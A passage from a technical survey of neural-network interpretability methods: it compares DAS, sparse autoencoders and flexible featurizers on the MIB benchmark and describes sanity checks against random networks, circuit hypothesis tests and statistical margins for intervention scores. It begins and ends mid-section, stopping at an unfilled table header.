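DAS scores highest on every variable, and SAE features score 3 to 9 points below masked neurons. Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS's directions are better units of analysis than single neurons, and that neither SAE features nor principal components improve on neurons. They also call SAE features the weakest option apart from the full vector, but principal components score slightly lower than SAE features on these five variables.

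An intervention with no effect would score about 50% for cities, which makes the scores there less impressive. DAS beats that baseline by only 8 points for country, but by 25 for continent. The letter of the correct answer, which the table leaves out, is much easier to transfer. At the best layer in Llama, swapping the full vector worked every time, probably because the activation there contains little besides the answer.

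### The case for sparse autoencoders

DAS has an advantage over SAEs because it learns its directions specifically for the variable under test, but that does not explain why SAE features also did worse than neurons. *MIB* used SAEs from two public collections, GemmaScope and LlamaScope, so differently trained ones might do better. However, Mueller and colleagues note that their result agrees with AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model's behaviour, in which SAEs performed poorly against simple methods.

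A stronger defence is that SAEs are meant to solve a different problem. DAS can look only for a variable that someone has already described. An SAE produces a list of candidate features, some of which may correspond to variables nobody had thought of. *MIB* does not test this kind of discovery, and Mueller and colleagues criticise only the use of SAEs for known variables.

But SAE training rewards features that reconstruct the activations while few are active at once. Joshi and colleagues point out that this produces one possible set of coordinates, without showing that the set is unique or that its features play a causal role. They suggest giving the autoencoder more informative data. One variant, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of inputs that differ in some unknown concepts. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers those concepts, except for their order and scale.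 But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, even this method can't separate them.

### Why the carry is hard to find

*MIB* found no convincing evidence of a carry variable with any method. On Gemma-2 2B, average scores ranged from 29% to 33%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. On Llama, DAS reached 65% at its best layer, but they see only faint signs of success there.

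They attribute the difference between the models to the fact that only Llama treats a two-digit number as one token.

The models may also be adding without a carry. Other researchers have reported that language models do addition with trigonometry, much like the small network for modular addition described at the beginning. A low score would be the correct result for a method that looked for a carry in such a model.

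Alternatively, the carry may be present in a form that DAS cannot isolate, because DAS looks for a variable along straight directions in activation space. Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that stored the items of a sequence at different scales of magnitude, which they compared to the layers of an onion. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a featurizer for curved or layered representations might find the carry. We can't tell from a low IIA alone whether the algorithm or the featurizer is wrong.

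### More flexible featurizers

In the 2025 competition, Lea Hirlimann's team entered two extensions of DAS. The non-linear version passes the features through a small neural network, and the simpler "orthogonal" version passes them through a single function that squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports these averages for Llama:

| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal version | Non-linear version |
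|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Position of the answer | 77 | – | 81 |
| Carry | 54 | 53 | – |

The gain from 58% to 70% on country is large because it more than doubles the margin over the 50% that an ineffective intervention would score. The simpler version did just as well on cities, so the extra network was unnecessary there. On the carry variable, the only new submission did no better than DAS.

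The competition's organisers warn that a flexible featurizer may itself learn the causal variable instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. They also say that the small neural network runs only during training. If the final featurizer is linear, its gains come from a better search for directions, and the warning applies less strongly.

### Aligning a network that has learned nothing

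The organisers' warning rests on a proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The proof shows that if the featurizer can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

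For example, every input to an addition network produces a distinct activation, so a sufficiently flexible featurizer can recover the input, such as 17 + 25, from the activation. The featurizer can then calculate the carry itself, store it in the first coordinate, and store everything else in the remaining coordinates.

The experimenter then replaces the first coordinate with 0, the carry from 30 + 47. If no real input produces this combination of coordinates, the featurizer can convert it back into any unused activation that makes the network answer 32. The network can then pass the test even if it never computes a carry.

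The theorem shows only that such a featurizer exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. In their first task, a network judges whether two statements, "the first two items are equal" and "the last two items are equal", have the same truth value. With linear featurizers, the two equalities were much harder to find in the third layer of a trained network than in the earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with non-linear featurizers. The most flexible featurizer also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

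The second experiment used IOI and four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With a flexible featurizer, the IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. Those models cannot do the task, so the featurizer must have supplied the missing computation. It could compute the sentence's structure from a middle-layer activation and replace that activation with one that made the later layers produce the correct name.

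However, the IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a featurizer to work on inputs unlike those used to train it. *MIB* already uses different names in its private test set for IOI, but its arithmetic inputs come from a limited set of two-digit numbers.

Another remedy is to allow only linear featurizers. In the largest Pythia model, a flexible featurizer had near-perfect IIA throughout training, even before the model learned the task at around step 3,000. The linear featurizer's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and neared perfect only at the end. This makes the linear result look more informative, though Sutter and colleagues, who share that intuition, say they can't justify it formally. In some cases, the linear featurizer's IIA was also higher than the model's accuracy.

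Researchers who restrict featurizers to linear maps will miss any variable stored non-linearly. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. If such models generally represent causal variables linearly, the restriction will cause researchers to miss little. But researchers who use only linear methods are unlikely to find a counterexample.

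One compromise is to report how accuracy rises with the featurizer's complexity. Researchers tried this with probes, which have a similar problem because a complex probe can memorise the answers it is supposed to find. They never agreed on the right balance between accuracy and complexity, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that the choice has to depend on the case.

### A carry that changes the answer by any amount

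Even linear featurizers can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained featurizers to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural, although English has no such rule. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both take "is". Yet on Pythia-1B, swapping the learned feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man strongly shifted the prediction towards "are".

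They explain this with two directions in the activation space. Activations for men and women differ along the first, and moving along the second changes the verb. The network may never connect them, but the featurizer can. Swapping one coordinate of a linear featurizer changes the base activation h_b to

h_b + ⟨r, h_c − h_b⟩ w

where h_c is the counterfactual activation. The direction r determines which difference between the inputs the swap measures, and w determines where the activation moves.

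Suppose an activation's first value is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, its second value is 0 for both, and the verb becomes plural when the second value exceeds 3. If r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 2), the difference measured along r is 2, and adding 2w moves the man's activation from (−1, 0) to (1, 4), which makes the verb plural. Ordinary DAS uses a rotation, which requires r and w to be the same unit vector. In this example, it could raise the second value by at most 1, which is too little to change the verb.

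Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than DAS. With this method, they could make the carry control the tens digit in Llama, where rotations alone had failed. But they could also make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy for each. Nobody supposes that the carry makes Llama add 7, so the method's success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses a carry.

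Removing the two learned dimensions from Llama's activations reduced its accuracy on addition only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The learned dimensions are therefore almost unnecessary for addition, unless other components compensated for their removal.

As a further check, they moved activations across the plane formed by the two dimensions and recorded the outputs. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other. When they repeated this for genuine subject-verb agreement, singular prompts lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural prompts lay in the region that produced plural verbs.

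The argument is stronger for gender than for the carry, because there is no reason for gender to affect the verb, while a carry should change the answer by 10 in ordinary addition. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that Llama may still represent a carry in a non-linear form.

Makelov and colleagues had earlier described similar misleading interventions, which combine a direction the network ignores with one that normally stays inactive. Zhengxuan Wu's group replied that a genuine variable may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using them doesn't make an explanation false. The gender example avoids this objection because the claimed rule is wrong whichever directions the featurizer uses. Deliberately absurd variables like this one could also serve as a routine control. If a method can align them as well as it aligns the proposed variable, a high IIA is not evidence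 for the proposal.

### Dividing the inputs into those an explanation covers and those it does not

An intermediate IIA may mean that an explanation is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a four-step method to tell these apart:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
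2. Find a candidate location for the variable, using DAS or another method.
3. Connect two inputs if swapping the variable between them gives the predicted output in both directions, then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

The first test of this method used a version of GPT-2 small trained to evaluate "(p and q) or r", where each of the three statements is true half the time. DAS found an early location that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The partition showed that the explanation worked among inputs for which "p and q" is false, where the answer is the value of r.

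The location probably carried only r. If so, the network after the swap has the counterfactual's r but the base's "p and q". If r is true, which happens half the time, the output is true, as predicted. If r is false, the output matches the prediction only when "p and q" has the same value for both inputs, which has a probability of 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The wrong explanation's expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81%, close to the observed value. An explanation can thus score around 80% while naming the wrong variable.

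Li and colleagues then added "p and q" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the procedure. This time they found a location for p, and they eventually recovered the whole formula. The network could have computed "(p or r) and (q or r)", which always gives the same answer, but the results supported the original form.

They also studied how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs passed the test in both directions. The partition showed that the hypothesis worked well when the question concerned one of the first three statements or the last, but not one in between. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by checking each position separately.

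A simple rule based on these positions selected a set of inputs with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier that used SAE features selected a set with an IIA of 98%. This is a better result for SAEs than those in *MIB*, and it supports their use for finding where an explanation fails. But the rule used only position, while the classifier used many features. A comparison with a classifier trained on raw neurons would show whether the SAE itself caused the improvement.

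The method needs a proposed algorithm to start from. Li and colleagues tested it mostly on explanations with a single variable, and they expect large groups with a high IIA to be harder to find when several variables interact.

Their RAVEL experiment shows that a high score within a group can also be trivial. They used MDAS to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1 8B, but the IIA on new inputs was only 14.3%. The partition produced one group made up mostly of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so an intervention that did nothing would also pass. The informative swaps are between cities with different languages, and most of those failed.

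## Judging explanations by eye, and the controls that judgement needs

Researchers usually come up with a causal variable to test by eye. For example, they read the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly, or study a heatmap, and form an idea of what the network is doing. They also treat such impressions as evidence that an explanation is correct, and several groups have tested how reliable these impressions are.

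### What analysts look at

| Material | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|
| A heatmap over an image | The classifier relied on the bird's head |
| The inputs that activate a neuron or feature most | The neuron responds to questions about songs |
| A short label, written by a person or a language model | The feature represents kindness |
| A diagram of a circuit, with a role for each part | One head finds the repeated name and another suppresses it |

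Methods such as DAS need hypotheses to test, and researchers can find them by visual inspection. For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for statistical tests of interpretability claims, exempts exploratory work from those tests.

Reading examples can also expose errors that nobody designed a score to catch. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had a language model label SAE features. It described one feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. But the three texts that most strongly activated this feature mentioned Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. A reader can see that the feature responds to "Stark".

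Some behaviour has no obvious measure. The logit difference used in *MIB* suits short answers, but nothing comparable exists for how a model develops an argument over several paragraphs, so an analyst may have to start by reading the model's output.

People find patterns easily. To judge whether a pattern means anything, an analyst needs to know how often a similar one would turn up if there were nothing to find.

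### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this kind of control to heatmaps. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A heatmap that explains what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

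They tried several popular methods. The gradient method shows how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation does the same but discards negative values on the way back through the network. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, and guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM result by the guided backpropagation result.

| Method | Heatmap after randomising the weights |
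|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes |
| GradCAM | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM | Hardly changes |
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | The signs change, but the object's outline remains |

The last row shows how the eye can mislead. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Suppose four pixels from a handwritten digit have values of 0, 0, 0.8 and 1:

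| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Heatmap, trained network | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | −2 |
| Heatmap, random network | 0 | 0 | −1.6 | 1 |

The two heatmaps show opposite directions for every effect, but both leave the background blank and highlight the digit. A viewer who looks only at the outline would find them equally convincing. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an ordinary edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, produces pictures much like those from guided backpropagation.

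Later work has narrowed these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version because its map for the trained network highlighted the relevant object, and its map for the randomised network looked different. When an image contains only one object, two networks may produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight.

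The result also depends on how similarity is measured. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Binder and others, who found that similarity can stay deceptively high because some of the input's structure survives the randomisation. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which studies a vision transformer that produces its own heatmaps, the maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their top 10% of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. Smooth maps with no negative values are bound to have a high cosine similarity. For example, (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the highest value falls on a different patch in each.

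The 2018 verdict on guided backpropagation therefore depends on the images. The broader warning about visual appeal still holds, and researchers still use the randomisation test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that randomising layers changed heatmaps moderately or strongly in several ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

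### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested the practice of naming a neuron after the examples that activate it most strongly. They ran BERT, a language model that can represent a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, on 624,712 sentences from four datasets.

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed by dataset. In Quora data, they were questions about what a particular song means. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they were about events on a given date, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. An analyst with only one of these datasets would have labelled the neuron with confidence. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

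The researchers also included two controls. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the set had been drawn at random:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest value along a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 14% | 38% | 48% |

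The last row shows that people don't see patterns in just any ten sentences. But random directions in the activation space looked as meaningful as neurons, so finding a clear pattern for a neuron is not evidence that the neuron is special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and resemble one another. The four datasets also occupy different regions, so the furthest neighbourhood changes with the dataset.

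Some directions did have a more general meaning. Among Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" became steadily less common as neuron 275 became more active. For 23–30% of the neuron–word pairs examined, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily within a single dataset as the neuron became more active. Only 7.4% of pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

The study covers one layer of one model, plus an informal look at two others, so it doesn't show that neurons in general lack stable meanings. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next word are less prone to the illusion, especially when the examples come from varied text, but concedes that it could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. Testing a label on several datasets is still sound advice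 and takes little effort.

A related problem is that an SAE feature can stop being active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often features stay active after such rewording in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k features with the highest scores. Suppose k is 2 and four features score 5, 2.1, 2.0 and 1. If the new wording lowers the second score to 1.9, that feature drops out, although the evidence for it has hardly changed.

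In GPT-2, increasing k from 32 to 128 lowered the survival rate of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while reconstruction of the activations improved. Common features were much more stable. A rare feature can therefore look coherent in its top examples and still be unreliable. But some of these features may respond to the wording itself, and should drop out when it changes. A training objective that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors raised the survival rate by 8.8 percentage points.

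### Readable features in random language models

Heap and colleagues applied the random-network control to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and made several altered versions of each. Some had entirely random weights, and one kept the trained word embeddings but randomised everything else. In a further control, they gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so the network's input no longer showed that two occurrences were the same word.

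They trained SAEs on every version and scored 100 features from each. A language model wrote a label for each feature from its top examples, then used only that label to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Features from the control with inconsistent word vectors scored near chance.

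The difference between the random networks and the control suggests that an explanation can score well just by identifying the word that activates a feature. A random network still turns each word into its own characteristic activation, which an SAE can pick out, so the label "the word 'papers'" is accurate even though the network has learned nothing about papers.

Heap and colleagues found that only trained networks had features that responded to many words and also matched their labels well. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spread across different words. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of three bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in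 this way.

The gap in label scores was larger in the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found that similar scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. SAEs may therefore still learn something from trained networks, as Heap and colleagues explicitly acknowledge, but a high average label score can't show that they do.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in activation space. The researchers fixed one of these at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or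 more.

These are results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The last row gives the score of a method with no skill:

| SAE | Reconstruction | Finding a concept with one feature | Editing facts about cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | – | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
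| No skill | 0 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

The columns differ in SAE design and number of active features, so only figures within the same column are comparable. The editing score is the average of RAVEL's cause and isolation scores, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.50.

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that random baselines match trained SAEs holds for the milder baseline, but the stricter baselines fall short on some tests. The milder baseline also scored 0.88 for label accuracy, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. On fact editing, random directions beat an edit that does nothing by 0.07–0.12, while the trained SAE beats it by 0.22–0.24.

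The milder "soft-frozen" baseline also leaves training considerable freedom. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction learned in training. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so training can give each feature a good deal of meaningful content. The researchers observed that decoder directions also stay near their starting points in ordinary training, so small movements may be enough for good scores. Either way, the scores do not show that an SAE has found the network's true features.

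Their experiment with artificial data makes the same point more directly. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly the right number of features. When some true features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. This failure isn't inevitable, since TopK recovered 99.9% when the features were equally common.

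Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict against SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SAEs with random or shuffled weights as controls, and adds a perfect SAE built from the known features of artificial data. A benchmark that ranked the perfect SAE below an ordinary one would be faulty, even if it gave random SAEs low scores.

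### Features that match a direction but have no effect

When researchers know a feature's true direction, they often count the feature as recovered if some sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature points in almost the same direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether such matches also have the expected causal effect. The test network compressed 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal counted a match if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90, then ablated the matching SAE feature and observed the output.

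In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matches were inert, meaning that the SAE feature never activated when the true feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 were inert. Some inert matches had a cosine of almost exactly 1.

An SAE feature can lie exactly along the direction of a network's feature and still fail to detect it. Suppose the network stores feature A in the direction (1, 0) and feature B in the opposite direction, (−1, 0). An SAE feature that points along (1, 0) matches both if one ignores the sign. When B is present, the encoder computes a negative value and replaces it with zero. Ablating the SAE feature then changes nothing, because it was already off. But setting it to a negative value adds B to the activation and steers the network successfully. Bal found five such pairs, so monitoring a feature and steering with it need separate tests.

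The poorly trained SAE also had a different problem. It allowed only a limited number of features to be active at once, and the matching feature was not among those selected. Better training can reduce this problem, but it does not remove the one caused by opposite directions.

Bal treats the figures as a guide to an easy case, not an estimate for large models. In a first check on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, only seven of 83 concepts had a match, and one of the seven matches was inert. With so few matches, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share that are inert runs from below 1% to 58%.

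### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, which made false positives more likely.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect with a BERT model whose weights are all random. The experiment ran 300 film-review sentences through the model and reduced each layer's activations to their main directions of variation. It then checked whether the position along each direction correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level.

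If someone runs 240 such tests on pure noise with a threshold of 0.05, about 12 will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0002. Weak correlations like those in the demonstration are not expected to pass this lower threshold.

A harder case is a real effect that does not come from the network's training. A probe trained on the random BERT's activations predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. A random network preserves much of the information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" predict a bad review. Correcting for multiple tests will not remove this result, because the activations do contain information about sentiment, so the right comparison is with other random networks.

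The paper therefore proposes running the same analysis on B randomised networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If three out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just low enough to be significant at the 5% level.

Some familiar results looked weaker when each comparison used 100 random networks. Probes for sentiment did better than chance at every layer of the trained BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. Where probes did not beat the random networks, they gave no clear evidence that training had added information, though the layers may still contain that information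 and training may have added some of it.

A third test, on place names, used Pythia-160M with randomised transformer layers but the trained word embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers preserved or slightly improved it. By the last layers, a probe explained clearly more of the variation in the trained model than in the random ones, so the trained model had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contained.

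The choice of random network determines what a comparison can show:

| What to randomise | What a higher score for the real network suggests |
|---|---|
| All weights | Training contributed something |
| All weights except the embeddings | The layers add to what the embeddings contain |
| One block of layers | The learned weights in that block matter |
| The labels | The result depends on the real link between inputs and labels |

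A partly trained network can serve as a further comparison, to show whether a mechanism appeared early or late in training.

Tests based on interventions also need these controls. For example, Sutter and colleagues' flexible featurizers reached perfect IIA on IOI in untrained models. But even if an explanation scores better on a trained network than on random ones, it may not be the only one that does, since many of the XOR circuits that Méloux and colleagues found could pass the same test.

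BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the interpretability of language models, devoted its 2026 Reproducibility Challenge to this kind of checking. It invited researchers to retest published findings with stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones, and on other models, datasets and languages. Researchers could also remove parts of a method to see which ones produced the reported gain, or test the method's usefulness with people. Submissions closed on 31 July 2026, and the organisers welcomed negative results.

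### Comparing circuits with random circuits

For circuits, a natural control is a random selection of connections from the same network. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi and colleagues formally tested whether a proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of all random circuits made of connected paths. They drew 100 such circuits for comparison. To pass at the 5% level, the proposed circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100, because a circuit better than exactly 90% of all such circuits would beat 95 or more of the 100 nearly 6% of the time.

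They applied the test to four circuits that analysts had found by hand. The circuits for IOI and Greater-Than beat random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. The Docstring circuit and the induction circuit, which continues repeated text, beat random circuits containing 30%, so none of the four is arbitrary.

However, beating a much larger random circuit is less impressive than it sounds. If a behaviour needs 20 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, it will contain all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so most random circuits of that size would be missing at least one.

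Three stricter tests compare a circuit with an ideal:

| Test | What an ideal circuit would do |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full network each do better on about half of the prompts |
| Independence | Once the circuit is ablated, the remaining performance is unrelated to the full network's |
| Minimality | Removing any connection matters more than removing an irrelevant one |

For equivalence, the researchers allowed the circuit's share of wins to be between 40% and 60%. For minimality, they added random paths to the circuit and used the effect of removing those paths as the standard for an irrelevant connection.

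Two circuits compiled with Tracr behaved as expected. Of the three tests, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the Docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. Removing about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, or 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit, reduced faithfulness only slightly.

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not reveal a difference, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference. They also found that the damage from removing a circuit can mislead, because with counterfactual ablation, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole network.

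### How many interventions are enough

Even a fair score has a margin of error, because researchers can try only a sample of the possible interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to calculate one. The method applies to any score between 0 and 1 that researchers average over independent tests, such as IIA. With n tests, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

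of the measured one, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 1,000 tests, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. To reduce it to one point takes about 18,400 tests. With only 50, the number of questions in *MIB*'s multiple-choice test set, it is 19 points.

This formula requires the experimenter to fix the number of tests in advance. People often check the results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good enough, which makes a favourable score more likely to occur by chance. Asiaee offers a wider margin that stays valid however often they check. In its simplest form, this margin is 9.5 points after 1,000 tests, instead of 4.3. A refinement that accounts for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to reach the same certainty in Asiaee's experiments.

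Researchers may also want to concentrate on cases where an explanation seems to fail. Suppose an explanation always fails on a rare kind of input, which makes up 10% of all inputs, and never fails otherwise. If rare inputs make up 55% of the sample, the measured failure rate will be 55%. To correct this, researchers can weight each test by the true share of that kind of input divided by its share of the sample. Rare inputs then get a weight of 0.10/0.55, and the estimate returns to 10%.

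Asiaee tested the method on simplified versions of networks that read handwritten digits and on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The tests confirmed some claims of high fidelity, but some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

### What a precise score can miss

A margin of error applies only to the kinds of inputs and interventions that the researchers chose to sample. In one of Asiaee's examples, each test swaps a random selection of an explanation's variables. Swapping each variable with a probability of 0.1 produces mostly mild changes, while a probability of 0.5 produces much more drastic ones. An explanation could do well at 0.1 and badly at 0.5, with a small margin of error in both cases.

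For example, an analyst could test the label "questions about what a song means" for neuron 221 in BERT on thousands of Quora questions and report its accuracy to within a percentage point. The figure would be correct for Quora, but testing more Quora questions would not reveal how the neuron responds to Wikipedia or novels. The analyst would have to suspect that the source of the text matters before thinking to test other sources.

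A score also tests only the hypothesis that someone has stated. In a check of GPT-2 small, Bal planned to measure the share of matches that were inert. That measurement could not have shown the more surprising observation, that a few SAE features kept appearing as the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. Bal found the same repetition in three separately constructed batches of concepts, then ruled out the wording of the prompts as the cause with a further control.

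## How explanation quality changes with depth and scale

An explanation that holds in one layer of a small network may fail in other layers, or in a larger network that does the same task. In a very large network, the method that produced the explanation may need too much compute to run, so nobody can check whether the explanation holds there. These problems are separate, since a method can be efficient enough to run on a huge network and still find poor circuits there, and a variable that is easy to isolate halfway through a network may be undetectable near its end.

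### Damage at different depths

One way to compare layers is to damage each in turn and measure how much accuracy the network loses. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) did this with a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. In each of the network's 16 convolutional layers, they zeroed groups of filters with similar weights. Each group contained between 1% and 25% of the layer's filters, and they repeated the test using every filter as a group's starting point.

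Removing filters did the most damage in the eleventh and fifteenth layers (numbered 33 and 46 in the paper, which also counts normalisation and other steps). Removing even a quarter of the filters in the thirteenth layer (number 40) did little damage, so the damage did not rise or fall steadily with depth. Meyes and colleagues had expected the early layers to matter most because they detect general features that many classes share. They suggest that other parts of the network duplicate those features, but not the ones in the eleventh and fifteenth layers.

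The ranking of layers also depends on how many filters the experimenter removes. When the share of ablated filters rose from 10% to 25%, the two critical layers stood out less, and the damage from ablating the third, sixth and seventh layers grew sharply. Redundancy would produce this pattern, since removing a few filters does little harm while their duplicates remain. The ranking also varies by class. For one class, the third and seventh layers were much more important than usual and the eleventh was less important.

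Meyes and colleagues then removed 25% of the filters in one of the critical layers, froze everything before it and retrained the rest. After one pass through the training images, the network's top five guesses included the correct class almost as often as before, within one percentage point. Even after repeated rounds had removed about 80% of the layer's filters, the retrained network came within four points, which shows that it could learn to do without most of the filters it had relied on heavily.

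These experiments show which layers the classifier depends on, but not what the layers represent or whether an important layer is easy to explain.

### Where a variable can be found

*MIB* tests every layer of a language model for a proposed variable. The earlier comparison of featurizers used averages over all layers, which hide a good deal. These are the IIA scores, in percent, for the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions:

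| Method | Llama-3.1 8B, average | Llama-3.1 8B, best layer | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, average | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, best layer |
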